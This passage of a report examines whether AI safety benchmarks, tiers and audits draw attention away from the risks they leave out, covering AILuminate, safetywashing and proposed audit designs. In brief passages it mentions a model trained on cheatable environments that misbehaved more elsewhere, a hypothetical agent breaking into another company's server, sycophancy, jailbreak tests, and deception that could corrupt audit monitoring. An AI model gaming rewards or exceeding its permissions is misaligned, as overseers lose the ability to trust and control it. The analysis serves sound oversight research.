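2. A group of specialised language models judges whether each answer breaks the rules. People check a small percentage of the judgements.
3. The system receives a grade on a five-tier scale from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each hazard.

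Five of the 12 hazards concern crimes or weapons: violent, non-violent and sex-related crime, the sexual exploitation of children, and indiscriminate weapons. The other seven are self-harm and suicide, sexual content, hate, defamation, privacy breaches, misuse of intellectual property, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law. The list covers some gaps in frontier safety frameworks, which set no tiers for privacy or self-harm.

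The benchmark omits discrimination, which Ghosh and colleagues discuss as a possible addition. A chatbot that never produced hateful text but recommended lower salaries for women would not be marked down in the hate category. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks set no level for discrimination either, so a company could earn a high tier and a high grade without anyone having tested for discrimination.

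AILuminate also grades only what a model writes, so an agent that agreed to stay within its limits and then broke into another company's server would still get full marks for its reply. Version 1.0 tests a single prompt and response in English, so it can't detect manipulation that develops over weeks of conversation. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the results apply only to the listed hazards and uses, and that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

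A reader who sees only the grade may miss that warning. Peter Mattson, one of the project's chairs, told AIwire that he wanted grades a non-expert could understand, but AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) notes that the grades are relative, not absolute measures of safety. On the results page of MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, "Very Good" means somewhat better than a reference system. If the reference system gave a dangerous answer to one prompt in 50, a Very Good system might do so for one in 60. No system in those results earned Excellent, so at least the top grade has not become meaningless.

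A combined grade can also hide a weakness on one hazard. If testers spread their prompts evenly over the 12 hazards, a chatbot that fails 2% of prompts on every hazard has the same average failure rate as one that fails 1% on eleven hazards and 13% on suicide. The separate grades for each hazard would show the difference to anyone who checked them.

Ghosh and colleagues intend the grades to steer effort. They suggest that developers use the detailed results to allocate resources and that organisations align their priorities with those of market leaders. An omission therefore matters more here than in a test used only for research. MLCommons has begun to widen the scope. Its product page lists French as available and Chinese and Hindi as in development, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a group working on a standard for AI agents.

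Companies also receive composite grades. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. OpenAI came top for risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and varied outside testing. The index appeared in July 2026, the month of the attack on Hugging Face. The graders may have finished before anyone knew about the attack, but the coincidence shows how a grade for the breadth of testing can leave out whether the testing is safe. But unlike a fixed list of hazards, human graders can raise new concerns, and in this edition they flagged the industry's turn towards military work.

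### Safety scores that rise with general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, examined whether safety benchmarks measure safety. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. Using a standard statistical method, they found the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for 71% of the variation. They used each model's position on this dimension as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher number always meant safer.

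| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | Reading a passage correctly | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
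| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the benchmarks in the top four rows are hard to tell apart from ordinary ability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks were like this. A company could raise its scores by training a larger model and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The larger model would also tend to know more about weapons and flatter its users more.

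Half the questions in the BBQ benchmark are unambiguous and are there to check reading comprehension. According to Ren and colleagues, developers including Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on those questions as evidence of safety.

The choice of formula can have the same effect. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, a simple version is

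(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Only the left-hand part measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but gives 100% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The overconfident model gets the better, lower score because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone.

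A safety improvement can be real even if the benchmark score correlates highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit, whatever caused the change. The companies with the most computing power may also have done the most safety work, which would produce a correlation even if the benchmark measured that work well. That can't be the whole explanation for TruthfulQA, because the correlation was still 0.70 among base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as chatbots.

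Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to spend less time on problems that larger models will solve anyway and more on those that persist or get worse, which would move some effort away from measured properties. They argue that benchmarks influence research funding, but they did not measure whether anyone neglected a safety problem because of a rising score.

Their results are for models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and the correlations may have changed since. Yu and colleagues cited the study in 2026 as a reason to doubt what safety scores mean, but they did not repeat the measurement. If new safety benchmarks were published with their own correlation with capability, as recommended, such updates would become routine.

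### What happens elsewhere when a score goes up

A correlation across models cannot show what happens when a developer deliberately pursues a score. An experiment could test this by training some copies of a model to raise the score, leaving other copies unchanged, and testing them all on something the score does not measure. If the trained copies did worse than the others on that test, training for the score would be the likely cause.

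Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training environments came close to this design. Training on tasks where cheating could raise the score made the model misbehave more in simulations of a different kind, which had no score. The experiment is good evidence about gaming, but weak evidence about what happens when a model earns a high safety score honestly.

Ordinary chat training, which pushes models towards answers that people like, offers a milder comparison. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, so the training seems to have made models more pleasant to use but made their confidence a poorer guide to whether they are right. However, chat training changes many things at once, and models were not randomly assigned to it.

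Other gains did carry over. Base models with more general ability scored higher on TruthfulQA, even before anyone had trained them to be truthful in conversation. Chat models' scores rose faster with general ability, with a slope of 38 against 31 for base models. Training for general ability and for conversation therefore appears to have helped models avoid misconceptions, which would be a spillover if neither was aimed at this test.

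Results on related tests diverged most clearly among 63 image-recognition models trained to withstand attack. The more accurate models did much better on naturally confusing photographs (a correlation of 0.98), but they tended to do worse on images that an attacker had altered slightly to mislead them (−0.42). Both tests are called robustness tests, but a developer who chose between these models on the photographs alone could easily pick one that is weak against attackers.

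Something similar might explain results from the AILuminate jailbreak test, which adds attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. MLCommons reports that none of 39 models did as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test. Developers may have trained their models on prompts like those in the ordinary test and neglected other kinds. The attacks may also just be harder, which would lower scores even if no developer had trained for the ordinary test. If neglect is the cause, then among models with similar abilities, those whose developers trained harder for the ordinary test should lose more under attack. Outsiders can't check this from the published results because MLCommons removed the names of the systems.

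Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only what training does to a model. Displacement is a change in people's effort, so the evidence for it has to come from studying people. A model's calibration can get worse without anyone working less on it, and a developer can cut its work on manipulation without any visible change in its next model.

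## Experiments on whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another

Researchers have tested parts of the displacement claim on people, but apparently never with an AI safety level or score. The public and policymakers might stop asking for protection against an uncovered risk, and professionals such as auditors might stop looking for it. Among the public, concern about one risk doesn't seem to reduce concern about others much, but attention is more limited than concern. Modest voluntary standards can also weaken public demand for stricter laws. There is less evidence on professionals.

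### Headlines about extinction

Critics who say that catastrophic risks crowd out present harms sometimes assume that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with preregistered hypotheses. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

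One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Not every study included all three ratings.

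The existential headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted p-values account for the large number of hypotheses, and values below 0.05 are conventionally considered significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
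|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point drop in perceived impact in the second study, and that drop narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The third study deserves more weight because it had more participants and each rated every statement instead of one per category. Its result for impact implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely.

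The experiments provide much less evidence about safety standards. Participants could rate every harm as serious without having to divide limited staff time among them. They also read a few headlines only once, whereas a standard shapes work for years. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly judges that the result counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

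### Worry and attention during the pandemic

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in psychology holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so those who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. Consistent with this, concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008. The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test, because a frightening new threat arrived suddenly almost everywhere.

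In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, they considered climate change just as serious as before. On the fourth, how serious it was for them and their families, their average rating fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even after three months of lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19.

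But they were talking about it much less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the total, so adding them to the total could not have cut the share by more than half. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found an even larger drop on Facebook in the United States, where the typical daily share of links about climate change fell from 0.25% to 0.05%. The number of such links fell too. Interest briefly recovered that autumn, during record wildfires.

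Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not decline. Their earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reports that people who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too. Anxiety may have spread from one threat to the other.

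Not all the evidence fits this division. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analysed nearly 24 million tweets about climate change and found less fear and anxiety in them when COVID-19 surged, most clearly in 2020. But it relied on software that counted emotional words, and the most worried people may have stopped tweeting about the climate. Surveys that follow the same people over time are better evidence about worry.

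Attention matters more than worry in judging whether one risk displaces another, because a safety team can remain concerned about manipulation and still spend no time on it. Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry. During the pandemic, public concern about climate change stayed almost constant while discussion of it more than halved, so Hoes and Gilardi's result can't rule out a similar loss of attention to AI's immediate harms.

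The pandemic is a poor guide to the size of any loss of attention, because a new AI standard is a far smaller event. There was also no unaffected group for comparison. Some of the shift in attention may have been sensible. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes "rational prioritization", in which people under acute threat deliberately set a slower hazard aside for a while.

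### Voluntary promises and demand for laws

Stories about extinction alarm people, whereas a safety standard tends to reassure them, and reassurance seems more likely to make the public stop asking for protection. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the effect of reassurance on voters, environmental activists and government officials. In all three groups, fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies reduced support for strict environmental laws.

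In Malhotra (2019), participants first said how strongly they supported measures such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then learned that companies might act voluntarily, for example by using 30% or 70% recycled plastic, with either half or all of the industry taking part. Finally, they answered the first question again.

The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised. In the researchers' simulations, supporters of strict regulation had the advantage in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry made a weak promise, and 4% when it made a strong one. A weak promise that everyone joined therefore gave companies most of the political benefit. If people react to AI in the same way, the number of developers with a frontier safety framework could reassure officials more than the frameworks' requirements do.

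These experiments show that a partial remedy can weaken demand for a full remedy to the same problem. Displacement of an uncovered risk would be closer to a promise about packaging making people care less about air pollution, which the experiments do not show. In two studies of corporate practices such as selling cage-free eggs, Dana and Nadler (2019) found that announcing a change can instead increase support for a law requiring it. The announcement may do this by drawing people's attention to the problem. An AI company that publishes a threshold for biological weapons could similarly prompt lawmakers to ask why other companies have none.

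### Labels and certificates for AI

A label can mislead through the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality improves people's opinion of others. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then asked them about three scenarios and about the technology in general. People who read the "trustworthy" guidelines rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent than people who read the "reliable" ones. The higher rating for ease of use looks like a halo effect, since an AI system can follow ethical guidelines and still have confusing controls. But the label did not significantly change how people judged the scenarios, so its effect on decisions may be small.

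Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested a certificate with a narrower scope. They asked 520 people to imagine letting an adviser invest inherited money for them. Participants got one of four advisers:

- an AI adviser with no further information
- an AI adviser that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased
- an AI adviser with a mathematical proof that it took the client's preferences into account
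- a certified human adviser.

Neither the certificate nor the proof made much difference to trust or to the amount people invested. Neither showed whether the adviser would choose profitable investments, so if participants had read them as general signs of quality, they should have invested more. Trust changed substantially when the researchers then told participants whether the investment had succeeded.

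This is evidence against a large halo effect, but not against a small one. With about 130 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation, and it will often miss anything smaller. The experiment also used imaginary money. In a survey that Tausch and colleagues cite, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser, but people may overstate how much certificates influence them.

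Other studies of AI labels have had conflicting results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one experiment in which labels increased trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, in which they did not. One explanation is a "tipping point" beyond which a system already seems trustworthy enough that a label does not increase trust further. If so, a grade would increase trust in an unknown chatbot more than in a famous one. Studies of the website seals described earlier also conflict, with some finding that seals increased shoppers' trust and others finding no effect.

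A label that readers ignore can still cause false reassurance if an institution relies on it. A purchasing department that accepts only certified products can overlook risks the certification doesn't cover, even if its staff don't trust the label. Experiments on consumers would not detect this mistake.

### Checklists and searches by professionals

A checklist might make professionals better at finding the hazards it lists and worse at finding others. Testing this requires some cases where the hazard is on the list and some where it isn't. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) had 90 advanced medical students diagnose six simulated patients. Some students wrote down every diagnosis they considered. Others did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses for the patient's main complaint, which included the correct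 diagnosis in only some cases. The benefit was uneven, as the paper's title indicates.

An average over all patients could hide harm caused by such a list. Suppose students diagnose 50% of cases correctly without a list, 70% with a list that includes the correct diagnosis, and 40% with a list that omits it. If the list includes the correct diagnosis in half of the cases, overall accuracy rises to 55%, even though students do worse on the other half. With these invented numbers, the list raises overall accuracy as long as it includes the correct diagnosis for more than a third of patients.

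Most checklist studies report only the overall result. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, describes four checklist studies. Two Canadian studies found better accuracy with checklists in cardiology, a third study concluded that checklists could prevent errors in emergency care by suggesting more possibilities, and the fourth found no difference from usual care. In *Diagnostic Errors*, trainees without checklists made slightly more errors than those with them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.56). None of these results suggests that checklists do more harm than good overall, but they can't show whether doctors overlooked unlisted conditions more often when using checklists.

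Software developers face a similar problem when they review one another's code, and researchers can study it by planting bugs. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 developers reviewed code with two unrelated bugs in separate files. The odds of finding one of the bugs were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. For example, if 60% of reviewers would have found it in the first file, only about 35% would have found it in the last. The order made no difference for the other bug.

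A safety standard leads auditors to examine its listed hazards first, so they may overlook unlisted ones, as happened with the first bug. But the experiment changed only the order of the files, and half of its evidence points to no effect. It also suggests that auditors could take the simple precaution of varying the order in which they examine hazards.

Reviewers can also benefit from being told where to look. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 students and practitioners reviewed code either with or without first seeing earlier reviewers' comments. The comments helped them find specific types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. An earlier comment about one fault may thus remind reviewers to look for similar ones, much as work on a covered risk can also help with a related one.

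### How to test AI levels and scores directly

No experiment appears to have shown people an AI safety level or benchmark grade and then measured how they treated the risks it left out. A survey experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes fairly close. AI researchers and members of the public imagined working for a company whose largest model they believed had subjective experience. Some learned that the company had safeguards against the model suffering, some learned that it had none, and the rest learned nothing about safeguards. They then said whether they supported the project. The experiment can show how safeguards affect approval, but not whether safeguards against one harm make people neglect another.

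A direct test on the public and officials could give everyone the same description of an AI company. At random, half would also see that it had earned a high safety grade, and half would see a list of the hazards that the grade does or doesn't cover. This creates four groups, including one that sees neither. Participants would then do two things:

1. Estimate the chance that somebody has tested the company's model for an omitted hazard, such as manipulation. A higher estimate among people who saw only the grade would be false reassurance.
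2. Decide how many of 100 inspection hours to spend on each hazard, with the option of leaving hours unused so that the budget is not fixed.

A careful reader who sees a high grade should shift hours to the hazards it omits, because the covered ones seem to be under control. If people who see the grade instead spend fewer hours on the omitted hazards, the grade has displaced attention. If the hours people spend on an omitted hazard have a standard deviation of 20, about 250 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-hour difference between two groups. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many people.

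Researchers could also run a conjoint experiment, varying the grade, the issuer and the number of companies taking part at once. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method in seven countries. Its respondents preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority, but the study did not test whether a company's good rating would weaken those preferences.

An experiment on professionals would need to give them a real search task. Researchers could plant 20 faults in a simulated AI system, divide them into two sets of ten, and give safety evaluators a day to find as many as they can. One group would get a standard listing the first set, another would get a standard listing the second, and a third would get no list. Each fault would be listed for some evaluators and unlisted for others, so differences in difficulty would cancel out. If a standard displaces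 attention, evaluators who have it would find fewer of the faults it omits than the group without a list would find of those same faults. Researchers could also pay half of the evaluators who have a standard a bonus for finding listed faults, to test whether the list alone causes neglect or only the reward for following it does.

A one-day exercise would still miss slower effects, such as a company deciding not to hire anyone to work on manipulation. To study those, a large developer could introduce a new standard in some product teams several months before others, choosing the order at random, and record the hours each team spends on each hazard.

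## Proposed safeguards and how far each has been tested

There is little direct evidence on how to keep an AI standard from drawing attention away from the risks it omits, because nobody appears to have run experiments on this. Most proposed safeguards come from economic theory or from other industries. The safeguard with the best record is adding the neglected risk to the test, as the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did for the passenger side of cars, but this works only after somebody has noticed the neglect. The other proposals are meant to reveal or prevent neglect earlier.

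### Certificates with exclusions and an expiry date

A simple remedy for false reassurance is to print an assessment's limits next to its result. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list the risks the auditor examined, the risks the auditor left out, and the reasons for leaving them out, such as a lack of money or the company's refusal to give access. This takes little extra work, because auditors already know what they examined.

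It's less clear that readers would notice stated exclusions. Windows 2000's security target, which set out what its evaluation covered, was public, yet Microsoft staff later presented the same rating for newer versions as a general measure of security. A short list of exclusions on the front page might work better than a long technical file. But nobody can list a hazard they haven't thought of, so a statement such as "we examined these four risks and no others" is safer than a list of exclusions that looks complete.

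Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models, filters and tools. They propose certificates that depend on stated conditions, such as a model version and its safety settings, and that lapse or drop to a lower status when those conditions change. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) specifies a digitally signed certificate that lists the permitted use, any conditions and an expiry date, which a hospital's or insurer's software could check automatically.

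Automatic expiry means paying for repeated assessments. It can also discourage repairs, because a company may delay fixing a safety filter if the fix would void its certificate, much as some operators of certified firewalls delay patches. If only large changes void the certificate, the company has a reason to describe a large change as a small one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how big a change should trigger a new assessment.

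### Auditing the company instead of one model

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed addressing narrow scope by auditing the whole company. Independent auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The paper's 48 authors don't necessarily agree with all of it. Some work for organisations that test AI models or other products, such as METR and UL Solutions, which might gain from more demand for audits.

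The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. According to the paper, California's and New York's laws on frontier models leave out the social category. The proposal leaves out slow changes across society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Brundage and colleagues checked their categories against the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The only incidents that didn't fit involved other kinds of AI or did little harm. This check is weak evidence that the list is complete, because a gradual loss of skills doesn't produce an incident to report.

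The main argument for auditing whole companies is that it helps to avoid abstraction errors, or judging the whole by one part. Brundage and colleagues describe four forms:

- Portfolio blindness: the auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier system elsewhere, such as an internal research model with wider permissions.
- Configuration drift: the model stays the same, but the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter, so the audit no longer describes the system people use.
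- Non-compositional safety: the parts are safe separately but not together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as an agent that carries out a long chain of actions.
- Boundary mismatch: the public product is secure, but the servers that store the model's weights are not. A thief could then run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

The 2026 break-ins show why the scope of an audit matters. An audit of Anthropic's public products that spring would have missed the open internet connection in its contractor's tests. A company-wide audit might have found the connection, but only if it had covered contractors.

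### Four levels of assurance, and whether they repeat the problem

Brundage and colleagues rank audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical work | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks on one system, relying heavily on the company's word | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out, practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
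| AAL-2, moderate | Months on one or more systems, with internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of access to all models, training data and safety decisions | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties, tampering in the hardware supply chain |
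| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied encryption |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

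The best evidence offered from the AI industry for company-wide audits is that British and American government testers found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. This supports letting outsiders test models, but it doesn't show that company-wide audits work, since the testers weren't auditing whole companies.

The levels could cause some of the false reassurance the paper warns about. An AAL measures confidence in a conclusion, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company that advertised "AAL-3" without the conclusion would invite the same mistake as vendors who advertised EAL4 without the security target.

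Higher AALs widen what an audit covers, which higher Common Criteria levels mostly didn't. An AAL-1 audit covers a single system, while an AAL-3 audit by default covers everything the company does. However, the proposal lets an audit focus on particular areas and requires the report to state which risk categories, or parts of them, the auditor assessed. A company might therefore reach a high level on information security without anyone checking whether its chatbot makes users dependent.

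Paying for a higher-level audit may also leave less money for wider coverage. At the paper's prices, the $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would buy roughly two or three AAL-1 audits of other systems or risks. The cheaper audits may well find more if the company is honest but has overlooked something, but they will probably miss anything it is hiding, since auditors at AAL-1 mostly take the company's word. The right choice depends on whether accidental omission or deception is the bigger worry, which a rule that always favours a higher level would not account for.

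A sensible precaution would be to quote a level only with the risk and system it covers. A buyer learns much more from "AAL-2 for misuse of the public chatbot" than from "AAL-2" alone.

### Open-ended testing and a duty to search

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In ordinary computer security, penetration testers look for unexpected failures and combine small flaws into a serious attack. Brundage and colleagues consider loosely structured red teaming essential for finding unknown problems, and they want auditors to be free to change their scope when they find something unexpected.

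Auditors might need a reserved budget to use that freedom. If a $500,000 audit set aside 20%, the auditor would have $100,000 to spend only on examining risks outside the agreed list. Without the reserve, the prescribed tests could easily take all of the auditor's time.

However, the results depend heavily on who searches. Two teams may find different problems, so their findings are a poor basis for comparing companies, and a team that finds nothing may have searched badly. A company could also cut the reserved hours when a release is running late. An experiment with planted faults could test the idea by giving two groups of auditors the same total hours, with a reserve for only one group.

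One safeguard is to require developers to search for risks that the standards don't list. The EU's code of practice already does this, but OpenAI's public framework under the code names no risks beyond the four it specifies. A company can comply by describing a search process, even if that process never finds anything. Requiring companies to publish the risks they considered and rejected, with reasons, would make this harder because outsiders could challenge their choices.

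### Hidden, rotating and random tests

Hiding what a test will cover is an old idea. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which parts the examiners would choose.

AILuminate's hidden prompts make it harder to train a model on the exact questions, but because its list of 12 hazards is public, they give developers no reason to work on any other hazard. Brundage and colleagues say that companies should promise not to keep private test questions or train on them, and that auditors could plant marked items to detect cheating. Rotating the hazards on a fixed schedule would make the test cover more of them over time, but a developer could neglect each one until its turn came, unless the hazards were chosen at random instead.

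Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when the benefits of randomness outweigh its drawbacks. They build on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model with two competing tasks. In their version, the principal wants the agent to balance the tasks, because work on one is more valuable when the agent also does the other. One task is easier for the agent, but only the agent knows which.

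If an agent knows in advance how each of two tasks will be rewarded, it concentrates too much on the easier one. Ederer and colleagues show that no transparent scheme with linear rewards gets both types of agent to work on both tasks, even if agents can choose from a menu of contracts. In their alternative, the principal chooses at random, with equal odds, between two pay formulas, each favouring a different task. The agent knows both formulas but has to decide how much effort to put into each task before learning which formula applies.

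Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between tasks A and B. The favoured task will pay $3 per unit and the other $1.

| Effort on A and B | Pay if A is favoured | Pay if B is favoured | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| 7 and 3 | $24 | $16 | $20 |
| 5 and 5 | $20 | $20 | $20 |

The average pay is $20 for any split, but only an even split makes the pay certain. A developer that dislikes risk will therefore move towards an even split, although it may stop short if task A is easier. The incentive is stronger with rates of $4 and $0, because putting everything into A would then earn either $40 or nothing.

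The cost is the risk itself. For any random scheme, there is a transparent contract that gets the same total effort and exposes the agent to less risk. Randomness is worth using only if the better balance makes up for this. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better in each of these cases:

- the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier
- the agent doesn't mind risk enough to work on both tasks
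- the principal doesn't care enough about balance.

Random schemes do best when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when it strongly dislikes risk and the principal can measure its work accurately.

AI developers probably know better than any auditor which hazards are easy to address, so the condition about private knowledge seems to hold. Balance across safeguards is also valuable where attackers can look for the weakest one. It is more doubtful that developers dislike risk enough. A rich company might treat a failed test as an ordinary business expense, unless failure would block the release of an important model.

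Random testing also helps only with hazards that testers might choose. If they pick 3 of 12 listed hazards at random each year, each hazard has a 25% chance of being tested that year and a 58% chance of being tested at least once in three years. A risk-neutral developer would neglect a hazard for a year unless the penalty for failing its test were more than four times the saving. A hazard outside the 12 would never be tested, so the developer could neglect it without risking the penalty.

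These results are mathematical. Ederer and colleagues also cite Bevan and Hood, who recommended, but did not trial, more randomness in assessing English health services after organisations had gamed the published indicators. Outsiders also can't easily check whether secret tests were fair.

### A minimum for every risk

An average lets a developer make up for a serious weakness with strengths elsewhere. Suppose two developers receive these safety scores out of 100:

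| Hazard | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 95 | 78 |
| Cyberattacks | 95 | 78 |
| Fraud | 95 | 78 |
| Self-harm | 95 | 78 |
| Manipulation | 20 | 78 |
| Average | 80 | 78 |

Developer A has the better average despite scoring only 20 on manipulation. If each hazard had a minimum score of 60, A would fail however well it scored on cyberattacks, and B would pass.

Saparning proposes a rule of this kind, with separate thresholds for risk, alignment, control, effects on third parties and how easily others can audit the system. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also clear the threshold. He defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so the rule makes sense only if a higher risk score means less risk.

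Separate minimums cause more safe systems to fail because of measurement error. If a safe system has a 5% chance of failing each test this way, and the errors are independent, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one of five tests and a 46% chance of failing at least one of twelve. Allowing retests would reduce this problem, but it would also give unsafe systems more chances to pass by luck.

As with a tier, a developer also gains nothing by exceeding a minimum. Developer A might even move staff from biological weapons risks to a much less serious hazard on which it had scored 59. Setting higher minimums for more severe hazards would help prevent this shift, but it wouldn't help with hazards that nobody scores.

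The best practical evidence is that cars' passenger-side protection improved after the insurance institute made it a separate condition of its highest award. But crash tests measure physical damage under fixed conditions, and a score for manipulation would be much less reliable.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case sets out the reasons for judging a model safe, rather than just reporting a score. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine an example whose main claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it. The first is that the model would not help attackers with conventional methods even if its safeguards were off, and the second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Each is supported by further claims, which ultimately rest on evidence such as test results.

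The argument in this example is that the model lacks the ability to do harm. A developer with a more capable model could argue instead that its controls would prevent harm or that the model is trustworthy. In each case, the structure lets a critic see which evidence supports which claim and where the argument is weak. Barrett and colleagues recommend having outsiders look for flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

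By itself, the structure of a safety case only organises what the developer has already considered, so a flawless case about cyberattacks would contain nothing about manipulation. The scope is wider if the main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk of any kind, because the developer has to explain why it thinks its list of hazards is complete. Outside critics can also widen the scope if they are allowed to question the main claim as well as the evidence.

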